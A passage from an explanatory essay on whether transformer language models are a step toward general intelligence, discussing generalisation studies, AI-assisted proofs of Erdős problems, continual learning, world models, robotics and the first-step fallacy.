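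Even irrelevant details can cause mistakes. The Yale Review describes a study by researchers at Apple that added such details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190, yet all the models did substantially worse on problems of this kind than on the originals.

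These results are good evidence that models up to 2025 relied partly on familiar conditions. They are weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger and have had far more training in reasoning. Astra could hardly have done so well on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to follow unfamiliar rules. But a model could be good at new games and still slip back into base 10 when doing arithmetic in base 9, because an unfamiliar game gives it no old habit to revert to.

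### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also make very accurate predictions without learning why they are right. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the model had to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

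The simulation used Newton's law of gravity, which in this setting is

F ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. Twice the distance means a quarter of the force. If the model had learned this law in order to predict the orbits, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the forces too.

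The team fine-tuned the model on some of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include distance. When the team instead trained a model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's law every time.

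This comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, so a model that is given only positions can't learn much about it. However, the distance can be calculated from the positions, so the missing masses don't explain why the formulas left distance out.

The result also bears on Scott Alexander's thought experiment, in which the simplest way to predict proofs perfectly is to have the structure of mathematics in the parameters. These orbits could be predicted more simply than by learning the law of gravity. The simulated planets did not affect one another, so each followed an ellipse around its sun, and a model can predict an ellipse without representing forces. Johannes Kepler predicted the orbits of real planets this way decades before Newton. Training on comets, moons and planets that pull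 on one another would have made this shortcut work less well, and the model might have learned something closer to the real law.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The model had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. In a simpler task, keeping track of a position on a short line, transformers did consistently worse than LSTMs and the other recurrent designs, including Mamba.

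The experiment shows that accurate predictions do not establish that a model has found the rule behind the data. This matters most for rules that nobody has written down, which a model could learn only by working them out. Large language models can apply Newton's law, which appears many times in their training text, so the experiment does not show that they lack it.

### Open problems in mathematics

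An unsolved problem is a good test of whether a model can go beyond its training data, because the data cannot contain a complete solution. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

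OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. One concerned Ramsey numbers. Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, but a group of five may not. Six is therefore the Ramsey number for two kinds of relationship, and Erdős wanted to know how fast this number grows as the number of kinds increases. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof can be verified without trusting the model, though someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

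Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". According to the magazine, one of the earlier solutions used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

But announcements of successes don't reveal how often models fail. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and did not say how many. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set out to measure the success rate. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each model got one attempt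 at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. The models had an offline library of mathematical papers but no internet access or human help, and they had to write their proofs in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and other changes to the set-up. All attempts together cost over $220,000.

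One of these three was a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 in the first example and 7/16 in the second. Mathematicians had found large sets for which it was about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

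The score of 2 out of 68 probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit distance result as an example. The original proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof depended on a theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

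By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. This is rapid progress on problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty. However, the total of 17 can't be compared directly with the earlier figure, because these efforts had no common limit on cost or number of attempts.

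The originality of the solutions is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to recognise a new idea. Human mathematicians also work mostly by combining existing methods. Astra proved one of the conjectures four times and appears, on first inspection, to have used three different arguments, which counts against simple recall.

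Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this is often the harder part of research, and their test does not measure it.

### Better learning or better preparation

The mathematical results show that leading models can do more in mathematics than retrieve stored answers, but the results are weaker evidence that the models can acquire new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models do well where they have extensive knowledge and where a program can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions. Developers have trained the models on a large part of the mathematical literature and on huge numbers of checkable problems. An open conjecture is therefore a new problem in a field where the models have had more training than in almost any other.

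The games in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, have unfamiliar rules but are easy enough for many people to finish within twenty minutes. None of these tests poses a problem that is both unfamiliar in kind and hard for people, such as learning an entirely new branch of science from a few experiments.

Preparation could explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games show the format, and a developer could have a model create thousands more to train on. OpenAI was studying the test, since it published its analysis of the harness five weeks before Astra's result. Outsiders can't check what Astra was trained on. General training in games and grid puzzles would also help, even if a company didn't intend it as preparation for the test.

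Preparation does not seem to fully explain these results. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, and Astra solved nearly all of them with fewer actions than most people need. The same model improved at research mathematics, where practice with grid games would hardly help. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though that data could have included a lot about the original Slay the Spire.

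By contrast, there is a strong case that preparation raised scores on ARC-AGI-2. The public puzzles closely resemble the private ones, new ones are easy to generate and check, and at least one leading model had learned the colour code. The rise from 3.0% to 92.5% is therefore weaker evidence of better learning than the rise on ARC-AGI-3.

The two explanations also overlap. A model that practised on enough different games might learn how to explore games in general, just as small transformers learned to fit new functions. The model would then be better at acquiring skills, but perhaps only within games.

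Testing models on a new kind of task before their developers can prepare for it is the best way to find out how far the ability extends. The models of March 2026 faced such a test when ARC-AGI-3 was released. Their success on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over, though the standard harness made the new test harder for them. The ARC Prize Foundation is working on its next test. If models trained before that test's release do well on it from the first day, preparation will be a much less plausible explanation for their success.

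## Learning after training and acting in the physical world

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in one session, but doing so doesn't change its parameters. A person who had played for an hour would still know the game the next day. People who doubt that transformers lead to general intelligence often point to this lack of lasting learning or to the models' lack of experience with the physical world. Either objection succeeds only if general intelligence requires the ability in question, the models lack it, and more of the same training can't supply it.

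### Why a deployed model stops learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving with experience without losing what one already knows. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old skills. A network with two parameters is enough to show how this happens. Its output is

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose the network first learns to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), with both parameters at 1. Its second task is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Training on the second task alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the error. The network now gets the second task right but outputs 4 on the first. Parameters of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training on the two together would find them.

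In a large model, each parameter serves many skills at once, so training on new material can erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, developers mix old material into any new training, which is expensive and requires keeping the old data. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter *Transformer*, explains that researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that larger language models may suffer from it more. The networks that came before transformers forgot in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

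Companies also have practical reasons to keep parameters fixed. One set of parameters serves millions of people, so if conversations changed it, hostile users could teach the model to be racist and well-meaning ones could gradually degrade its skills. A safety test result also holds only until the model next changes, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out. Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid some of these problems, but the customer would have to teach a new copy from scratch after every upgrade.

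### Notes, retrieval and long inputs

Chatbots that seem to remember a user are mostly looking up facts that the product saved from earlier conversations. This works well for anything that can be written down briefly, such as a deadline or a preferred spelling.

Notes work less well for knowledge that nobody can put into words. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it couldn't explain how it had recognized him. It had learned his style from training data, and a note saying "writes clear, explanatory pieces" would not have been enough to identify him. Lee argues that scientists constantly gain this kind of knowledge as they look at their results, and that a model with fixed parameters has no reliable way to do so.

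A long input solves part of this problem because it can hold the raw examples instead of a summary. But Lee notes that the limit for leading models has stayed at about a million tokens for a couple of years. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish that much text in about six working days. A new employee often needs six months to become useful, and much of what she learns in that time isn't text.

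Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between writing notes and retraining. It keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has almost 17 million entries. LoRA can represent a correction to it as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which have about 65,000 entries in total. Companies use LoRA to adapt models to particular customers, but the correction is too small for large changes of skill, and someone still has to choose the training data.

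### How much data a model needs

Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, a yearly contest for language models trained on little text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times as many. Dwarkesh Patel puts the ratio at a million in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He doesn't explain the figure, but it is only about four times the Qwen3 ratio.

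The comparison is a little unfair, because no thirteen-year-old knows organic chemistry and fifty languages. The best entry in the first BabyLM contest also did well on grammar tests after training on 100 million words, but nobody has made anything like a general assistant from so little text.

Driving shows a similar gap. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, another *Transformer* article, contrasts the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. Waymo drove most of its miles to carry passengers, so the total doesn't show how many the system needed, and learners have also watched traffic for years. Even so, few people would expect Waymo's methods to produce a safe driver in 1,500 miles.

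A system that learned on the job would need both data efficiency and continual learning, which are separate problems. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, worked out that if a continual learner learned 100 times more slowly than a person, its manager would have to show it each task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten.

### Sutton's objection and Patel's

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn from the wrong source, because text shows what people said in a situation but not what would have happened if the model had acted. Sutton thinks intelligence consists of pursuing goals and learning from the consequences, so a system that stops learning on release lacks the main part of intelligence.

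Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar fault, because it usually aims at a finished strategy. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a setting in which learning never ends. Sutton prefers the never-ending kind because of his "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains it, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge is only approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it.

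In July 2026, Richard Sutton left the start-up Keen to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

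His confidence is based on a method called continual backpropagation, which he and colleagues at the University of Alberta described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th because the networks gradually lost the ability to learn anything new. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline by resetting a few little-used units at a time. The result is important, but losing the ability to learn is a different problem from forgetting, and the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

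Sutton has also claimed more than the evidence supports. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models* reports that in June 2026 he said generative AI could not make real discoveries because it imitates its training data and can't judge its own output. Astra's mathematical results count against this. He could fairly reply that reinforcement learning and proof-checking programs supplied the judgement, but developers added both to a language model without replacing it.

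Patel shares much of Sutton's goal but disagrees that language models are a dead end. In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded after the interview, he compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still a sensible way to build an industrial economy. Imitating people gives a model enough competence to start learning from experience. A system that starts with random behaviour would almost never complete a difficult task, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build the kind of successors Sutton wants.

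Patel's own objection is about which skills a company can train. He argued in June 2026 that a program must be able to check the result of a task, and that the task must also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Programming is grindable, but ordering from a real web shop isn't, because the shop will block the bots. Patel took this as one reason why models had been slow to learn to operate computers. He expected simulated websites to solve that problem, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since done well on part of a computer-use test. But nobody can build a copy of an election campaign or a new company and run it a thousand times, so the skills these require have to be learned from a small amount of unrepeatable experience.

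Patel himself gives the best answer to his own argument. Training happens only once, so its inefficiency may not matter if the finished model learns quickly within a session and the session can last for months. He replies that an input that grows with everything the model has ever seen eventually takes too much computation to process, and that people seem to benefit from compressing experience because it forces them to find the general rule. He adds that a company wastes useful information when it discards what its model learns from millions of real assignments.

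### The linear algebra test

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and studies how brains learn, thinks long inputs fail for a deeper reason. When a person learns a subject over months, he argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), her brain changes physically millions of times, and each change builds on the ones before. A model trained to imitate her has fixed parameters, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary calculations it makes for each token.

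In the discussion under the post, Byrnes imagines training a language model only on text from before linear algebra existed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer.

1. The concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and nobody can understand that without knowing what a matrix is.
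2. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A single pass through the model therefore allows a limited number of steps, one after another.
3. If understanding the subject from nothing takes more steps than that, the model will not understand the textbook well enough to write a useful next token.
4. Writing notes doesn't help, because the notes join the textbook in the input, and on the next pass the model has to make sense of both from nothing again.

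The fourth step is the weakest. One commenter replied that text carries results from the last layer of one pass back to the first layer of the next, which is how reasoning models get around the limit on steps. A model could write an explanation of matrices using concepts it has already learned, and later passes could use that explanation as input. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that work well for it. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so more text of the same kind can't solve the problem. The commenter conceded that the process might be messy and very inefficient, but thought much useful research doesn't require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

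Nobody has run this experiment, but Google has run a smaller one. It gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and reported in 2024 that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Later research on language models found that most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and little from its grammatical explanations. These findings fit Byrnes's view quite well, since the models gained little from explanations of rules, and matching new words to old concepts is much easier than acquiring new concepts.

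Even so, Byrnes's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. A few dozen layers do limit what a model can do in one pass, but nobody knows how many steps a good explanation of eigenvectors requires. If GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, the number of layers may no longer set the limit. His argument also leaves open whether a developer could add a separate procedure that trains the model on what it has just worked out. He doubts that this would work for language models, but he states this as a belief and does not argue for it in the post.

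### How long a new paradigm would take

In May 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if language models can't become AGI and a new paradigm is needed, that wouldn't put AGI far in the future. He names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus as his opponents and doesn't mention Byrnes, though some of his readers contrasted his argument with Byrnes's.

His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Applied to waiting times, it says that if t years have passed since the last breakthrough, then

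chance of waiting more than s further years = t ÷ (t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the next advance of that size comes within nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that the number of researchers is growing fast, and that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new idea as soon as they find it.

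The answer depends heavily on when one starts counting. Catastrophic forgetting has been a known problem for more than 35 years, so the same formula gives a 25% chance of a solution within about 12 years and a 50% chance within 35. Alexander could fairly object that hardly anyone had a commercial reason to solve it until recently. But his calculation gives the chance of some advance as important as the transformer, which might not be the advance that general intelligence needs.

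He argues more persuasively that companies will keep scaling language models while it pays, and will try the many alternatives researchers have already proposed if it stops paying. A new paradigm would then begin where the old one stopped, so a missing ability would delay progress without making the earlier work useless. This assumes that the new method can build on the old models, which Sutton's plan might not do, since it starts again from different principles.

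### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers now have several ways to add new knowledge to a transformer's parameters without destroying much of the old. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show a model a worked example, which temporarily improves its answers through in-context learning, and then train the same model to give those better answers without the example. Because the model is trained on its own text, its parameters have to change less than they would if it were copying text from another source. That fits Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation made a model forget more than reinforcement learning did.

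Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own parameters when the input contains something surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA trains one network to read a document and immediately produce a LoRA correction for a second network. So far no method is best at everything. Methods that rewrite the prompt pick up a new task quickly but do worse on later tasks, while self-distillation accumulates knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts.

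The company Cursor already uses learning from use in a product. It trains its programming model, Composer, on how customers respond to its suggestions, and has released updated versions as often as every five hours. This is still far from how an employee learns one firm's habits, because all customers get the same updated model and each lesson takes a great many examples.

People inside the leading companies have been more optimistic than Patel. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of November, no leading company is known to have released a model that updates its parameters from each user's work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the methods may nonetheless be closer to working than most people assume. Others think the model itself doesn't need to learn. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast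 With Richard Sutton* points out that a whole system, including its notes and tools, can learn continually even if the model inside it never changes.

The lack of lasting learning therefore seems to be a missing component rather than a flaw in the transformer's basic design. General intelligence probably does require lasting learning, as Hendrycks and colleagues meant to show with the zero for long-term memory storage in their test. But developers can change a transformer's parameters whenever they like. The hard parts are choosing what to train on and protecting old skills, and any neural network would have the same difficulties. Data efficiency is the more serious problem. Nothing in this research brings a model close to learning as much from 100 million words as a thirteen-year-old does, and there is no obvious component to add that would.

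### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun argues that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. In talks he often compares a language model's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. The largest models train on nearly the same amount, thirty trillion tokens of text at about three bytes each.

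These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what she saw a moment before, so the data contains far less information than the byte count suggests. Children who are blind from birth also develop ordinary general intelligence. But they still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they push a cup off a table, so LeCun could still be right that general intelligence requires some experience of acting in the world.

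What he thinks is missing is a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that a system can plan before it acts. He also thinks that predicting raw data is the wrong way to get one. Nobody watching a car approach a junction could predict how every leaf on the trees will move. A model that tries to predict every pixel spends most of its effort on such details, or produces a blurred average of the possibilities. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary instead. An encoder E turns each scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the list for the next scene. When the system plans actions, training reduces

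error = distance between P(E(present scene), action) and E(next scene)

The encoder can omit the leaves if they are unpredictable and keep the car. But it could reach zero error by producing the same list for every scene, so designers have to add something to prevent that.

Meta, where LeCun worked until late 2025, tested the idea on robots with V-JEPA 2. Researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To have a robot move an object, they gave the model a picture of the desired result. The model considered many sequences of movements and predicted a summary of the scene each would produce. It chose the sequence whose predicted summary was closest to the picture's summary. The robot made the first movement in that sequence, and then the model planned again. In laboratories that were not in the training data,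 the robot picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. With Octo, a transformer trained to imitate recorded robot movements, the success rates were 15% and 10%.

This is good but limited evidence that planning with a world model can work on unfamiliar objects. There were few attempts, the tasks were short, and the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to extend the method to abstract problems such as entering a new market. So far, the published evidence for his approach comes mainly from the work at Meta.

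V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers. LeCun objects to training on text and to predicting every detail of the data, so his own system would count as support for the transformer as a design. A JEPA model can also learn to predict well without finding the law behind its data, which is the problem Vafa and colleagues found with simulated orbits.

### Gato, one model for six hundred tasks

In 2022, DeepMind tried the most direct way of extending a language model to the physical world. It turned all its training data into tokens, including pieces of images, button presses and robot arm movements, and trained one transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next token. The model, Gato, learned 604 tasks from recordings of experts, most of which were programs that specialised in a single task. On more than 450 tasks, it reached at least half of the expert's score. Nando de Freitas,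 one of its developers, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that the rest was a matter of scale.

Gato could perform an impressive range of tasks, but learning some of them did little to help it with others. When stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm, it succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a program trained only on stacking. The team also kept four tasks out of training to see whether Gato would learn them faster than an untrained copy. Its earlier training helped with some of them, but not with the Atari game Boxing. A larger model might have transferred more, but the team had to keep Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

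### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Transfer improved when developers started from models already trained on images and text from the web. Google DeepMind built RT-2 in 2023 by training such a model further on robot recordings, with each movement written as a short string of numbers. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mostly from robot data. The web data included enough about what objects look like and what people use them for to help the robot choose the right one, though it contained no instructions for moving a robot arm.

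Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, used the same approach in π0.5 in April 2025. Its robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they often needed more than one try. About 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing household tasks, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as the web or other kinds of robot. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. This is some of the clearest evidence that training in many homes can substitute for training in the one where the robot will work.

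Results from outside the companies are more modest. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, more than 300 times in their own laboratory, and on average it got about 42% of the way through a task. A contest in late 2025 tested robots on 50 longer household jobs in simulation. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished jobs. Claude Fable 5.2's large improvement on simulated robot tasks suggests that progress in 2026 has been fast, but the tasks were different and the scores come from Anthropic.

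Robots now also learn from their own experience. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence let a newer model practise while people corrected its mistakes, then trained it to favour the actions that had worked. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry. The company trained the model after collecting the experience, so the robot did not learn during the tasks themselves.

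AGI, in the sense of matching people at cognitive tasks, requires an understanding of what actions lead to, but it doesn't strictly require skilled hands, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that a transformer can acquire that understanding, at least in small, predictable worlds. The robot results suggest that the gap in physical skill comes mostly from a lack of experience. No collection of recorded movements is comparable to the text on the internet, and a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake and try again a thousand times. A method that learned from much less data would help more than a new kind of network.

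## When an advance counts as a step toward general intelligence

Transformers don't learn from their work after release, and they need far more data than people do. Whether they are an unfinished start on general intelligence or no start at all depends on what makes an advance count as a step. People were arguing about that long before anyone built a transformer.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

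The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" in the 1960s for a mistake he saw among AI researchers, who took limited early success as a sign that they would reach their ultimate goal. Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and reviewed its history in 2012. First-step thinking, he wrote, "has the idea of a successful last step built in". Someone who calls a program the first step toward AI assumes that a path leads from one to the other, which is the point in dispute. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing to climb.

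In a better-known comparison, his brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Mount Everest instead and explains why the mistake is tempting. A climber at the top really is closer to the moon, by about 9 kilometres out of 384,000, but no amount of further climbing will get them there.

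In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls it a fallacy to believe that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She gives three examples. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of a revolution, IBM described its Watson system as "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence", which is almost the title of Scott Alexander's essay on GPT-2. Mitchell thinks the names of tests encourage the mistake. When programs scored higher than people on tests of question answering, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only very limited kinds of reading, and programs could often find the answers through statistical shortcuts.

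The comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone knows that trees fall far short of it. Nobody knows the route to general intelligence that well. The fallacy therefore shows that an early success doesn't prove there is a path to general intelligence, though there may still be one.

Mitchell's own history of the field describes a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, to be the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. Nothing the machine had done justified this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems, and an "AI winter" of reduced funding followed. Yet today's language models descend from that kind of network. Expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists, attracted similar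 hopes in the early 1980s but contributed much less to present systems, so the size of the promises would not have shown which approach would matter more.

Dreyfus also made predictions that failed. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's argument that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people.

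In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from early 2025, Bergstrom and West apply the idea to language models. They make fun of people who admit that the models can't do mathematics yet but insist that "they will only get better". They are right that past progress guarantees nothing, but the models did get better at mathematics, and the following year OpenAI's were disproving conjectures by Paul Erdős. Bergstrom and West also give two reasons to expect a limit, which are that text written by people will run out and that models trained on other models' output get worse. These reasons are more useful than the name of a fallacy because people can check them. So far, developers have avoided part of the problem by training models on their own solutions after a program has confirmed the answers.

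### Performance and competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, explains why a single success can make an AI system seem more capable than it is. He separates performance, how well a system does a particular task, from competence, the wider ability that a person who did the task equally well would have. Chess programs on ordinary laptops play better than any human ever has, but the programs of 2015 couldn't explain in general terms why a kind of move was good, and could teach beginners only by playing against them.

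His other example is a photograph of a baby with a stuffed toy. A program could already label it correctly. A person who can label it also sees where the baby is, knows how a baby's parts fit together, and could work out where to hold a bottle, but the program might have given the same label to a collage of baby parts.

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, describes a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park. If a stranger tells us what the picture shows, we assume he also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him, "We use cues from how a person performs any particular task" to estimate how well that person would do at something else. This works for people because human abilities tend to occur together, but it gives wrong answers when we apply it to machines.

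Current models can look at a photograph and answer the frisbee questions, so the gap between performance and competence can shrink, but someone still has to measure it each time. The general factor in models' test scores helps us judge competence, but it doesn't rule out contrasts that would be very strange in a person, such as GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new information.

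Models also have subtler gaps. Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken, for example about where a toy is. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models have passed such tests, but that small changes to the tests can make them fail, and that what models write sometimes doesn't match what they do when they act as agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientists van Rooij and Guest call current AI systems "decoys". They worry that researchers will mistake success at particular tasks for human-like cognition. That is a fair warning to psychologists, but a machine could be general without being much like a person.

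Brooks wrote that nobody knew how far neural networks would go. He said many researchers had been sure for years that backpropagation, the main method for training them, had no future. "They were wrong," he added, though he thought they might easily have been right.

### Sufficient, a component, or a dead end

An advance can relate to AGI in three ways. It is *sufficient if extended* when more of the same, such as larger models, more data and more of the kinds of training already in use, would produce AGI. It is a *component* when AGI requires it but also requires something that more of the same won't supply. It is a *dead end* when a system that reaches AGI will use nothing important from it.

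Early aviation has examples of each, if the goal is to fly people across the Atlantic in an aeroplane. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was close to sufficient if extended, since a much larger and more powerful biplane made the crossing in 1919. Otto Lilienthal's gliders of the 1890s provided a component, because an aeroplane needs wings, but a bigger glider could not have made the crossing. Machines with flapping wings were a dead end for this purpose, even when they briefly left the ground.

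The Wrights' aircraft and Lilienthal's gliders were both steps, so a critic who denies that transformers are a step has to argue that they are a dead end. Most critics argue only that transformers are not enough. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), for instance, argues that AGI is unlikely to come from scaling language models alone, partly because they need so much data and computing power and tend to store knowledge as a vast collection of special cases, where people form compact abstractions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) considers, for each missing ability, whether the current paradigm can supply it or the gap is structural. Even if a gap is structural, transformers could still be a component of a general system.

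### What the AAAI survey asked

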